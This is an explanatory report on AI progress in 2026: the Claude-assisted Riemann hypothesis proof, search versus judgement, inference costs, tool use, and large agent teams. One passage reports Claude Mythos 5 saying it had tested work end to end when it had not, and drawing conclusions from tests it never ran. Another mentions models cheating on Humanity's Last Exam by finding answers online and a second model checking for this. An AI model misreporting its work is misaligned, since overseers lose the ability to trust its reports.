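The zeros control how regularly the primes occur. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly *x*^*θ*. Before October 2026, nobody had proved that the zeros obey such a limit for any *θ* below 1. One of OpenAI's October results, which took more than the usual three hours, proved it for 7/8. There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16, and a *θ* of 7/8 allows an error of roughly 100 trillion. The Riemann hypothesis would cut this to roughly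 100 million.

Anthropic described an earlier attempt in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to work on the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none succeeded. Sumner, whose contribution was mostly encouragement, told it to try again. For a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's work. They did not prove the hypothesis, but Claude combined results from several earlier papers to show that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the 41.6% mathematicians had previously shown.

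The full proof came from a much closer collaboration. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November after months of work with Claude. Most of what is known about who did what comes from Alpöge himself.

Alpöge's plan grew out of a method Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a similar result with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If its degree is 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. If it is also zero ten times over at each solution, as (*x* − 3)^10 is at 3, the equation has at most ten. This repetition, called *multiplicity*, is hard to reproduce with whole numbers because that would require something like differentiating them.

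Alpöge had seen two different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real one. There they replaced multiplicity with *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested studying the primes up to *x* with a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, each taking the place of an extra repeated zero, so the primes up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Claude also supplied technical mastery of a field in which Alpöge is not an expert, and he says Claude was far ahead of him by the end.

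*How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The first and hardest uses the chains to show that a certain sum over primes stays below a limit not much more than √*x* on long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sum over that limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a known symmetry to rule out zeros to the left of the line, since any such zero would have a mirror image to the right.

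Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper because a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Volunteers certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement and that the proof is valid. To check validity, they used several programs written independently in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound.

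Checking the proof took far less work than finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one checker went through the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 parallel threads. Ordinary proofs take much longer to check. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a draft proof of over 900 pages that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that readers using AI models reported problems with the draft within hours. But four days later, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) described mathematicians as still working through it, although Masullo had first shared his work months earlier.

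People have been slower to understand Alpöge's proof than computers were to check it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims. It does not yet prove any of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean version for those. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a Lean proof of only about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

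The proof shows what a skilled mathematician and an AI system can do together on a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years. It is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone, because Alpöge chose the approach. The October release is better evidence of that, since most of its results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine account that Torres summarises. Few people expected either kind of progress so soon. Williams reports that experienced forecasters had estimated a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include Riemann's, by the end of the year.

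### Whether brute search explains the results

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than between 1992 and 2025 combined, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

A sceptic might attribute this to brute search. A computer can disprove some conjectures without any insight into why they fail, by generating millions of objects and testing each one until it finds a counterexample, much as FunSearch tested collections of cards. If AI systems mostly worked this way, most of their results should be counterexamples.

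Counterexamples make up only a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that 78 of the 372 results in the October release, or 21%, were counterexamples. Most of the other results prove something about infinitely many cases, which nobody can do by testing cases one at a time.

The amount of computing used is also evidence against brute search. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. A 60-page proof is perhaps 50,000 tokens long, so this is enough for 20 to 400 drafts, with nothing left for scratch work. In the earlier example, a system that got half its steps right needed a million drafts to produce one correct 20-step proof. The model must therefore have chosen promising steps, or noticed its mistakes early, much more often than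 it would have by chance.

None of this rules out search through ideas. Claude's 650 failed attempts and the longer effort that followed were both searches. An AI system that knows most of the published literature can try a method from one field on a problem in another and check whether it works. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". A mathematician who knew the trick could have tried it on both problems, but only after thinking of them, and would have had far less time than an AI system to try it on thousands of others.

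Search and judgement are also hard to separate, as they were with AlphaGo Zero. Developers train models on problems with checkable answers and reward the attempts that succeed, so a finished model's good judgement may come partly from earlier searches.

Solving a problem doesn't always produce a useful result. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, but Lean can't check whether anyone has understood them.

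### Choosing between safety proposals

Success in mathematics may not carry over to work that is harder to check. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A more important example is AI safety research, where no program can check whether a proposed project is worth doing.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge safety proposals by comparing their choices with those of experts on 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

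With 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by five percentage points, so a score slightly below chance doesn't mean that a model prefers bad proposals. But there is no sign that newer models are getting better at judging proposals, even though they solved dozens of famous mathematical problems in the same months. The result also differs sharply from that of *TasteVal*, where Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than experts at choosing machine-learning experiments. A model in *TasteVal* sees the result of each experiment before it chooses the next one, whereas in *TASTE* it has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it.

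A weak judge wastes most of the benefit of search. Suppose an AI system writes 64 proposals and a judge compares them in pairs in a knockout tournament, so the best proposal has to win six rounds. If the judge picks the better proposal 60% of the time, the best one wins with probability 0.6^6, or about 5%, compared with 1.6% if the judge picks at random. A judge who is right 77% of the time raises this to 21%, and a perfect judge to 100%. In practice, the judge would do better when one proposal is much stronger than the other. Asking the same model to judge each pair many times would help only if its mistakes were random. If it consistently prefers proposals that sound ambitious, for example, the votes will all repeat the same mistake.

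The experts are also imperfect checkers. They can agree with each other and still be wrong, and it may take years to find out which proposals were good.

### How much each extra try costs

When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a chart of the model's scores in a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of the chart. A hundred times as much test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The returns were *logarithmic*, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute added about the same amount, here 30 percentage points. If a score of 20% cost $1, a score of 50% would cost about $10 and a score of 80% about $100.

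Getting the same improvement from training would have taken even more compute than search. Ord estimates that OpenAI would have needed 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful attempts. In Hex, however, Jones found that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord compares the costs of AI agents and people as tasks get longer. He uses data from METR, a group that tests AI models, on how long a software task can be before a model fails half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes. Eight hours of a person's work costs about eight times as much as one hour. An AI agent is often much cheaper on short tasks, but on longer ones more spending brings less and less progress, and eventually almost none. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour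 of human work on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks, the same as a human engineer. o3 cost $350 per hour on the longest tasks it could manage. Some of the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, and Ord thinks they may be several times too high.

Epoch AI agrees that new abilities are often expensive at first, but replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year, as chips improve, smaller models catch up with larger ones and models learn to reason more briefly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and only 5 million in December, when it cost about a third as much. Epoch AI also thinks the estimate of 10,000 times rests on too little data, because OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis and better training methods can greatly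 improve the returns.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, since Ord describes how much more computation improves results today and Epoch AI describes how the price of computation changes. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 30 points and prices fall tenfold in a year, somebody with a fixed budget gains 30 points a year. But whoever wants the best result available today still has to pay for each tenfold increase at today's prices. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on standard tests than in real use, so the measured fall in prices may overstate the real one.

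Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. Assuming a more cautious fourfold yearly fall in the cost of computing, they calculate that a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. At that price, almost anyone could afford searches that only the largest AI companies can run now.

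## Using existing tools and writing new ones

The searches in mathematics and programming relied on programs outside the model, such as Lean, to check its answers. Tools can also calculate, look things up, keep records and operate other computers. A model that can program can write new tools as well.

### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a user asks what it would cost to have Claude Fable 5.2 read 3,417 documents of 2,860 tokens each. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens of input. The previous version cost $10, as Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, points out. A model that finished training before the release on 9 November 2026 can't know the new price, and it might also get the multiplication wrong. With a search engine and a calculator, it can work out the answer in six steps:

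1. The software around the model adds a description of each tool to the model's input, with its name, its purpose and the information it needs.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, naming the search engine and the words to search for.
3. The software recognises the request, checks that the model has permission and runs the search.
4. The software adds the results to the model's input, and the model reads the price there.
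5. The model asks the calculator for 3,417 × 2,860 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000, and gets back 78.18.
6. The model needs nothing else, so it tells the user that the job would cost about $78.

With the old price, the answer would have been about $98.

The model writes requests and reads results, and other software does the rest. A tool can therefore work perfectly and still leave the model with a wrong answer. For example, if a search returns an out-of-date price, a calculator can multiply it without error and the total will still be wrong.

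### Writing, running and repairing a program

When no existing tool fits, an agent can write a program. Suppose a company asks an agent to add up 40,000 invoices stored in a file. The agent's first program stops partway through, with an error message that "1,250.00" could not be converted to a number. The agent reads the message, works out that the comma is the problem, adds a line that removes commas and runs the program again. This time the program finishes and prints a total.

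The error message acted as a checker, but only for mistakes that stop the program. If the file listed refunds as positive numbers with a note in another column, the program would add them instead of subtracting, and no message would appear. A careful agent would compare the total with a figure the company already had.

Agents use the same loop on much larger jobs. For example, Genewein and colleagues describe agents translating Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

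Programs can also reduce how much a model has to read. HackerNoon describes a feature called *programmatic tool calling*, which Anthropic introduced alongside Claude Opus 4.5. The model writes a short script that makes all the tool calls, instead of requesting them one at a time. If a job takes 50 calls and each returns 2,000 tokens, separate requests add 100,000 tokens to the model's input. A script can go through the same results and return one line. But the model never sees the 50 results, so it may miss a problem that it didn't write the script to look for.

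### What tools supply that the network lacks

Exact arithmetic is the simplest case of using an existing tool. A language model without tools writes the digits of a product one after another, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. A code interpreter computes the same product correctly every time.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Without a search engine or a database, the model has information about later events only if the user describes them.

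A model lacks lasting memory because its weights don't change as it works. It can use what is in its current input, but it forgets whatever drops out. Anthropic ran into this limit when it tested Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model in June 2026, on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The model could use up to 10 million tokens per question, far more than it can read at once, so the software shortened the input whenever it reached 200,000 tokens. The model answered 88% of the questions correctly. Shortening loses detail, but an agent can also save notes to a file that it or another copy of it can reread later.

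Tools also let a model act. An agent can send an email, change a customer's record or use a program made for people by reading the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this kind of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Even 40 minutes is a long time for one task, so agents that use ordinary software often work far more slowly than processors allow.

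### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Anthropic gave it to Mythos 5 twice, once without tools and once with tools for searching the web, opening web pages and running code. Each attempt could use at most a million tokens. Anthropic also reports scores with and without tools on CharXiv, which asks questions about charts in scientific papers.

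| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
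| CharXiv | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.9% | 93.5% | 4.6 |
| CharXiv | Claude Mythos Preview | 86.2% | 92.5% | 6.3 |
| CharXiv | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 9.4 |

On these tests, adding tools raised scores about as much as using a better model. Opus 4.8 with tools came within about a point of Mythos 5 without them on Humanity's Last Exam, and beat it on CharXiv. Tools also narrowed the gaps between Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 was 2.2 points ahead of Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, but had no lead with them. Perhaps the newer model could recall some facts that the older one had to look up.

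Other tests show much larger gains. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, normally passed 29.8% of the 100 real tasks in GDP.pdf, which involve PDF documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic's own software for running the model raised this to 72.7%, and Python tools raised it to 87.6%. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model scored 29.6% on Chartography, a visual test, without tools and 83.0% with a tool for cropping images and a place to run code. On BenchCAD, where a model writes code that reproduces a three-dimensional object, tools raised the overlap with the correct shape from 0.37 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. A model with tools can run its code, look at the resulting object and fix the code.

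The model is the same with and without tools, so its weights can't explain the difference in scores. But the difference depends on both what the tools can do and how well the model uses them. Anthropic switched on several tools together for Humanity's Last Exam, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from search and how much from calculation. The GPT-5.5 and Gemini scores come from other published results, so a bigger gain for GPT-5.5 doesn't mean it uses tools better.

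A model with web search could also cheat by finding the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, had another model check the records for cheating, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Such cheating seems to have had little effect on the scores. When Anthropic (2026) improved its detection method, it found three more cases for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the score fell only from 53.1% to 53.0%.

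Humanity's Last Exam probably understates how much tools help in ordinary work. A knowledgeable model can sometimes work out the exam's fixed answers without tools, but it needs them for a task like updating a customer's record. The exam is also going out of use, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among older tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead.

### From using tools to making them

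A tool is worth keeping if it saves more work than it took to make. If an agent spends 30,000 tokens writing and testing a tool that saves 2,000 tokens per use, the agent breaks even after 15 uses.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, had a strong model make tools for a cheaper one. GPT-4 saw a few examples of a type of problem, wrote a Python function to solve it and tested the function on more examples. GPT-3.5 then used the function on new problems of the same type. This raised its accuracy at scheduling meetings from 19% to 100%. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose only from 66% to 80%, probably because GPT-3.5 still had to turn each puzzle into a form that the function could use.

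*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) put GPT-4 in the video game Minecraft. The agent chose its own goals, wrote a short program for each one, and repaired the program using error messages and reports from the game. When a program worked, the agent stored it in a library, where later programs could call it. A program for making a pickaxe, for example, could use an earlier one for collecting wood.

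The experiment then tested whether the library was useful in a new world with new tasks, such as making a diamond pickaxe. The agent attempted each of four tasks three times. It succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it, but it was faster with the library. The diamond pickaxe took about 19 rounds of writing and revising programs with the library and 36 without. A different agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts without Voyager's library and succeeded in four with it. So the programs were of some use even to an agent that had not written them, although the new world had the same rules and materials as the old one.

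### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites such as an online shop and a forum. After an agent appeared to have completed a task, it wrote functions for the steps that might be useful again, such as searching for a product. It then repeated the task with the new functions and kept them only if they worked. The agent completed 40.4% of tasks, compared with 32.7% for one that kept nothing and 36.3% for one that saved its methods as written instructions. It also needed fewer steps. Some functions still worked on other websites, but the agent had to rewrite those that depended on the original site's layout.

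In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent write tools while it was repairing software. It began with only a command line, and its instructions encouraged it to write scripts for searching or editing code whenever they would help with the current bug. With the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fixed 75.4% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A similar agent without these instructions fixed 70.6%, or 24 fewer bugs. Mythos 5 has since scored 95.5% on this test, which leaves little room for such gains.

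*SkillsBench* (2026) tested whether agents do better with *skills*, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that explain how to do a certain kind of work. Skills that people had prepared raised agents' average success rate by 16.2 percentage points, but skills that the models wrote for themselves before starting gave no benefit on average.

The different results may come from when the agents wrote their tools. On WebArena and in Minecraft, the agents tested their programs and kept them only after a successful attempt. In *SkillsBench*, they had to write down a method before trying the task, so they could draw only on what they already knew. The human-written skills could also contain knowledge that the models lacked. Self-written tools therefore seem to carry over to new tasks when those tasks share steps with earlier ones and the agent has confirmed that the tools work.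 None of these comparisons shows that an agent can prepare useful tools for a field where it has no experience and no way to check them.

Even the successful comparisons show moderate gains, between five and eight percentage points in the two from 2025. The tasks were short, so the agents had little time to make up for the effort of building a tool. An agent that worked in one company for months might gain more, but it would also have to maintain its tools as the company's software changed.

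### Agents against paid freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Each agent received the client's instructions and files and could use ordinary software to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and counted it as a success if they thought a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

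At launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Agents often delivered files that would not open, or left out parts of the project. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 17.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Vonk. That is equivalent to 99 projects.

The human baseline is one professional with software. The rapid rise shows that agents can now complete many whole projects that clients used to pay people to do. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tools, because the models changed too. In 2025, agents with less capable models already had software and still failed almost every project, so access to tools was not enough.

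Agents have also improved quickly at using business software. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Claude Fable 5 scored 17.4% in June 2026. Vonk reports that Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% five months later, slightly below the 53.9% scored by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Other work remains harder for agents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is compatible with the freelance results, because a freelance project comes with instructions and a clear end product, while an employee often has to know what colleagues want and which details matter.

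### Mistakes over hundreds of calls

Long projects can take hundreds of tool calls, and an agent can make a mistake on any of them. If mistakes are independent, an agent that makes one on 1% of its calls and corrects none has a 37% chance of getting through 100 calls without a mistake, and only a 5% chance of getting through 300. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the chance that none remains after 300 calls rises to 74%. When any remaining mistake would ruin a long project, success therefore depends heavily on whether the agent checks its work.

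Agents sometimes fail to check even when they could. Anthropic gives five examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In one, it reported that a new software release was working well without verifying this enough. In another, it said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. It also concluded that it had found a security problem based on a test it never ran, and it risked disrupting a meeting because it had not checked its memory, which contained a solution. Better tools would not have prevented these mistakes, because the model failed to use the ones it had or misreported what it had done.

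*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how reliably models answer questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. The 544 questions come in groups of four similar ones. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four questions in a group right only 86% of the time.

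Most of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions all right 89% of the time. A 3% error rate looks small on an exam, but it would make a long chain of unchecked steps very unreliable. However, Kelly and colleagues chose questions that would be surprising for a leading model to get wrong, so they are not a random sample of easy tasks.

### Weaknesses in seeing and judging

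Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, reasoning longer from the wrong count won't correct it.

Tools can help with some visual problems. Opus 5's score on Chartography nearly tripled when the model could crop images and run code, probably because cropping let it enlarge small details. But the model still has to decide where to look and recognise what is there. An agent that uses software through a screen depends on its vision at every step, and if it misreads a button, the software will carry out the wrong command.

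Poor judgement is harder to fix with tools. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which biology experts worked with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' submissions, and most participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours they had without it. Yet the model cited research that was only loosely relevant and exaggerated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic calls these failures of judgement "subtle yet pervasive". No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

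Tools add most to a model's abilities where somebody has already turned the judgement into a procedure, as in a calculator or a proof checker. A search engine, by contrast, can find more papers, but the model still has to judge which of them matter. Similarly, a model that can't recognise a promising research idea won't write a reliable program for recognising one.

### Judging a mind together with its tools

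Krakauer argues that measuring intelligence without tools makes little sense. In his view, testing a tool-using model without its tools is like testing a literate person without letting them write. He notes that human brains have changed little in the last 50,000 years, and attributes most of what people have achieved since to language, writing, mathematics and institutions. He concludes that intelligence belongs to the combination of an individual and its tools. On this view, a model with a code interpreter and a web browser has a different intelligence from the same model alone.

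He also looks for signs of this in test scores. As newer models entered his data, the common factor behind their scores shifted from tests of carrying out procedures towards tests of knowledge. He suggests that tools had taken over the procedural work, letting models specialise in applying knowledge. The evidence is weak. The largest shift came from adding one model, DeepSeek V3, and removing it moves the factor almost as far. The tests were also designed for models without tools, so the scores aren't direct evidence for his explanation.

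The argument about people and writing does not depend on those statistics, and it is convincing if the question is what an AI system can achieve. It also supports Burnell and colleagues' recommendation to test whole systems and give people the same tools.

Scores without tools are still useful. Fable 5's results on GDP.pdf ranged from 29.8% to 87.6% with no change to the model, so a combined score for a model and its tools can become out of date as soon as someone improves the software. A combined score also doesn't show what would happen if the search engine failed or an employer restricted access to it. A company that wants to limit what an agent can do needs to know which abilities the agent would lose without its tools and which it would keep.

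It is harder to separate an agent from its tools when the agent wrote them. Voyager wrote and tested the programs in its library itself, so taking the library away is more like erasing a person's notes than taking away a calculator. If the agent can write the programs again, removing them only slows it down.

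## What running many agents at once adds

An agent can call other agents as tools, which lets it assemble a team. By autumn 2026 some teams had thousands of members. A team may finish a job sooner than a single agent would, or finish one that a single agent could not. The ability to do additional jobs matters more than the time saved for how far AI could get ahead of people, and it is much harder to measure.

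### How a team divides and merges its work

Suppose a company wants a report on 50 possible suppliers. A lead agent gives five suppliers to each of ten other agents and tells them what to look for. The ten agents search the web at the same time, and each writes a short summary. The lead agent reads the summaries, asks for more detail where two of them conflict, and writes the report.

Merging is easy here because no supplier's entry depends on another's. It is harder when agents change the same thing. If two agents edit one program and each assumes the other's part hasn't changed, the program may break even though both did good work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) mentions the workarounds of giving the agents different files or giving each agent its own copy of the project. Separate copies only postpone the problem, since somebody still has to combine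 them.

Another approach is to have several copies of a model attempt the same problem independently. Epoch AI gives two products from 2025, Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro, as examples. The copies don't have to communicate, but a checker has to pick the best result, and no copy can use what another learns.

Sharing ideas can greatly improve agents' chances when a problem needs several of them. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding each one. An agent working alone has a one in 10,000 chance of finding both. If 500 agents work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds both is about 5%. If they share what they find, different agents can supply the two ideas, and the chance of getting both rises to nearly 99%. This assumes that agents can recognise a good idea before the proof is finished, since otherwise they will share many bad ones too.

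### Finishing sooner and solving more

How much time a team saves depends on how long it takes to merge the work. Suppose a job would take one agent 1,000 hours and divides perfectly, but a lead agent needs six minutes to read each agent's report. With *n* agents the job takes

1,000/*n* + 0.1*n* hours

A hundred agents need 20 hours, 10 for the work and 10 for the reading, and no other number of agents would finish sooner. A thousand agents would need 101 hours, because the lead agent would spend 100 of them reading. The team can avoid this by adding coordinators. If every ten agents report to one coordinator, every ten coordinators report to another, and the last ten report to the lead agent, each level of reading takes an hour. A thousand agents then finish in four hours, including one for the work. However, some detail is lost at each level of summaries.

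Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent sends other agents to look things up. Working in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. The agents together also scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own research test. But they used 3.75 times as many tokens, and Epoch AI attributes many gains of this kind to the extra tokens.

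A single agent couldn't simply have used those tokens itself. If a job has five parts that each take 100,000 tokens, an agent that does them in order starts the fifth with 400,000 tokens of earlier work in its input, most of it irrelevant. If five agents take one part each, none of them has that earlier work in its input. Part of a team's advantage therefore comes from getting around one agent's limited memory, and that part should shrink as models get better at handling long inputs.

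### Three large teams

Three projects from September and October 2026 used very different numbers of agents. The last column shows the agents' total work, assuming they all ran from start to finish.

| Project | Agents | Time taken | Total agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting brain-cell data | 1,946 | 32 minutes | About 1,040 hours |
| Searching DNA databases | About 950 | 21 hours | About 20,000 hours |
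| Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 880,000 hours |

The brain-cell project began with an atlas from the biotechnology company PerturbAI. It records what happened to more than 7.7 million cells in the brains of young mice when researchers disrupted 1,947 genes associated with disease. OpenAI analysed the atlas with PerturbAI and the research institute Scripps Research, and announced the work in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. According to *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, agents separately analysed how cells responded and searched the scientific literature for explanations. The system then merged their findings into a map that links genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms.

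This was mostly a gain in speed. One agent working at the same pace around the clock would have needed about six weeks. The researchers estimate that a person would need several months to a year. But EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) points out that they assumed a reading time for each gene and paper rather than timing anyone.

There is some evidence that the team's reports were better too. Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which came from the team and which from a single agent. In 60 judgments, they preferred the team's report 45 times and the single agent's 10 times, with five ties. On the largest workload, the team cited more than 700 sources, while the single agent cited 11. A report with more sources can easily look more convincing without being more accurate, and nobody has yet tested the leads. One lead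 is a possible link between cholesterol transport and nerve cell death. The agents suggested it because disrupting a gene called Dctn1 increased the activity of genes that help make cholesterol.

### A new enzyme system and who found it first

The DNA project shows how a team of agents can help by reading more than people can. Biologists already search DNA databases with software, but they have to specify in advance which features it should look for, so it misses oddities they did not think of. A human expert can notice these but can't read billions of sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues gave this job to copies of Claude, which surveyed 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

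That is about 2 million groups per agent, or 26 a second for 21 hours, so the agents can't have read them all closely. Like the OpenBSD search, this one worked by narrowing down the candidates. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and picked 20 for further study. One of the best was a family of enzymes in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. A row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, sat next to the enzyme's gene. Records of the agents' work show that Claude found the family by looking directly at the DNA and noticing the repeats.

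Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Claude needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". The comparison to CRISPR attracted attention because biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of a gene-editing method, as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

The discovery may not have been new either. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that a biologist from Copenhagen said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) covers the dispute for CNN. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team had shared with Claude.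 He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team cannot see them, the New York Times reported in September.

The records show how Claude spotted the repeats, but they can't settle how much people influenced where it looked. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the project still shows that 950 agents can get through a huge database in a day, but it is weaker evidence that they can decide for themselves what is worth finding.

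### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a *singularity*, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a singularity can form, both as a paper and in Lean.

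OpenAI launched the agents on 1 September 2026 and had its answer on 5 September. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean. MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* says the agents tried different approaches, exchanged intermediate findings and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to consolidate the promising ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

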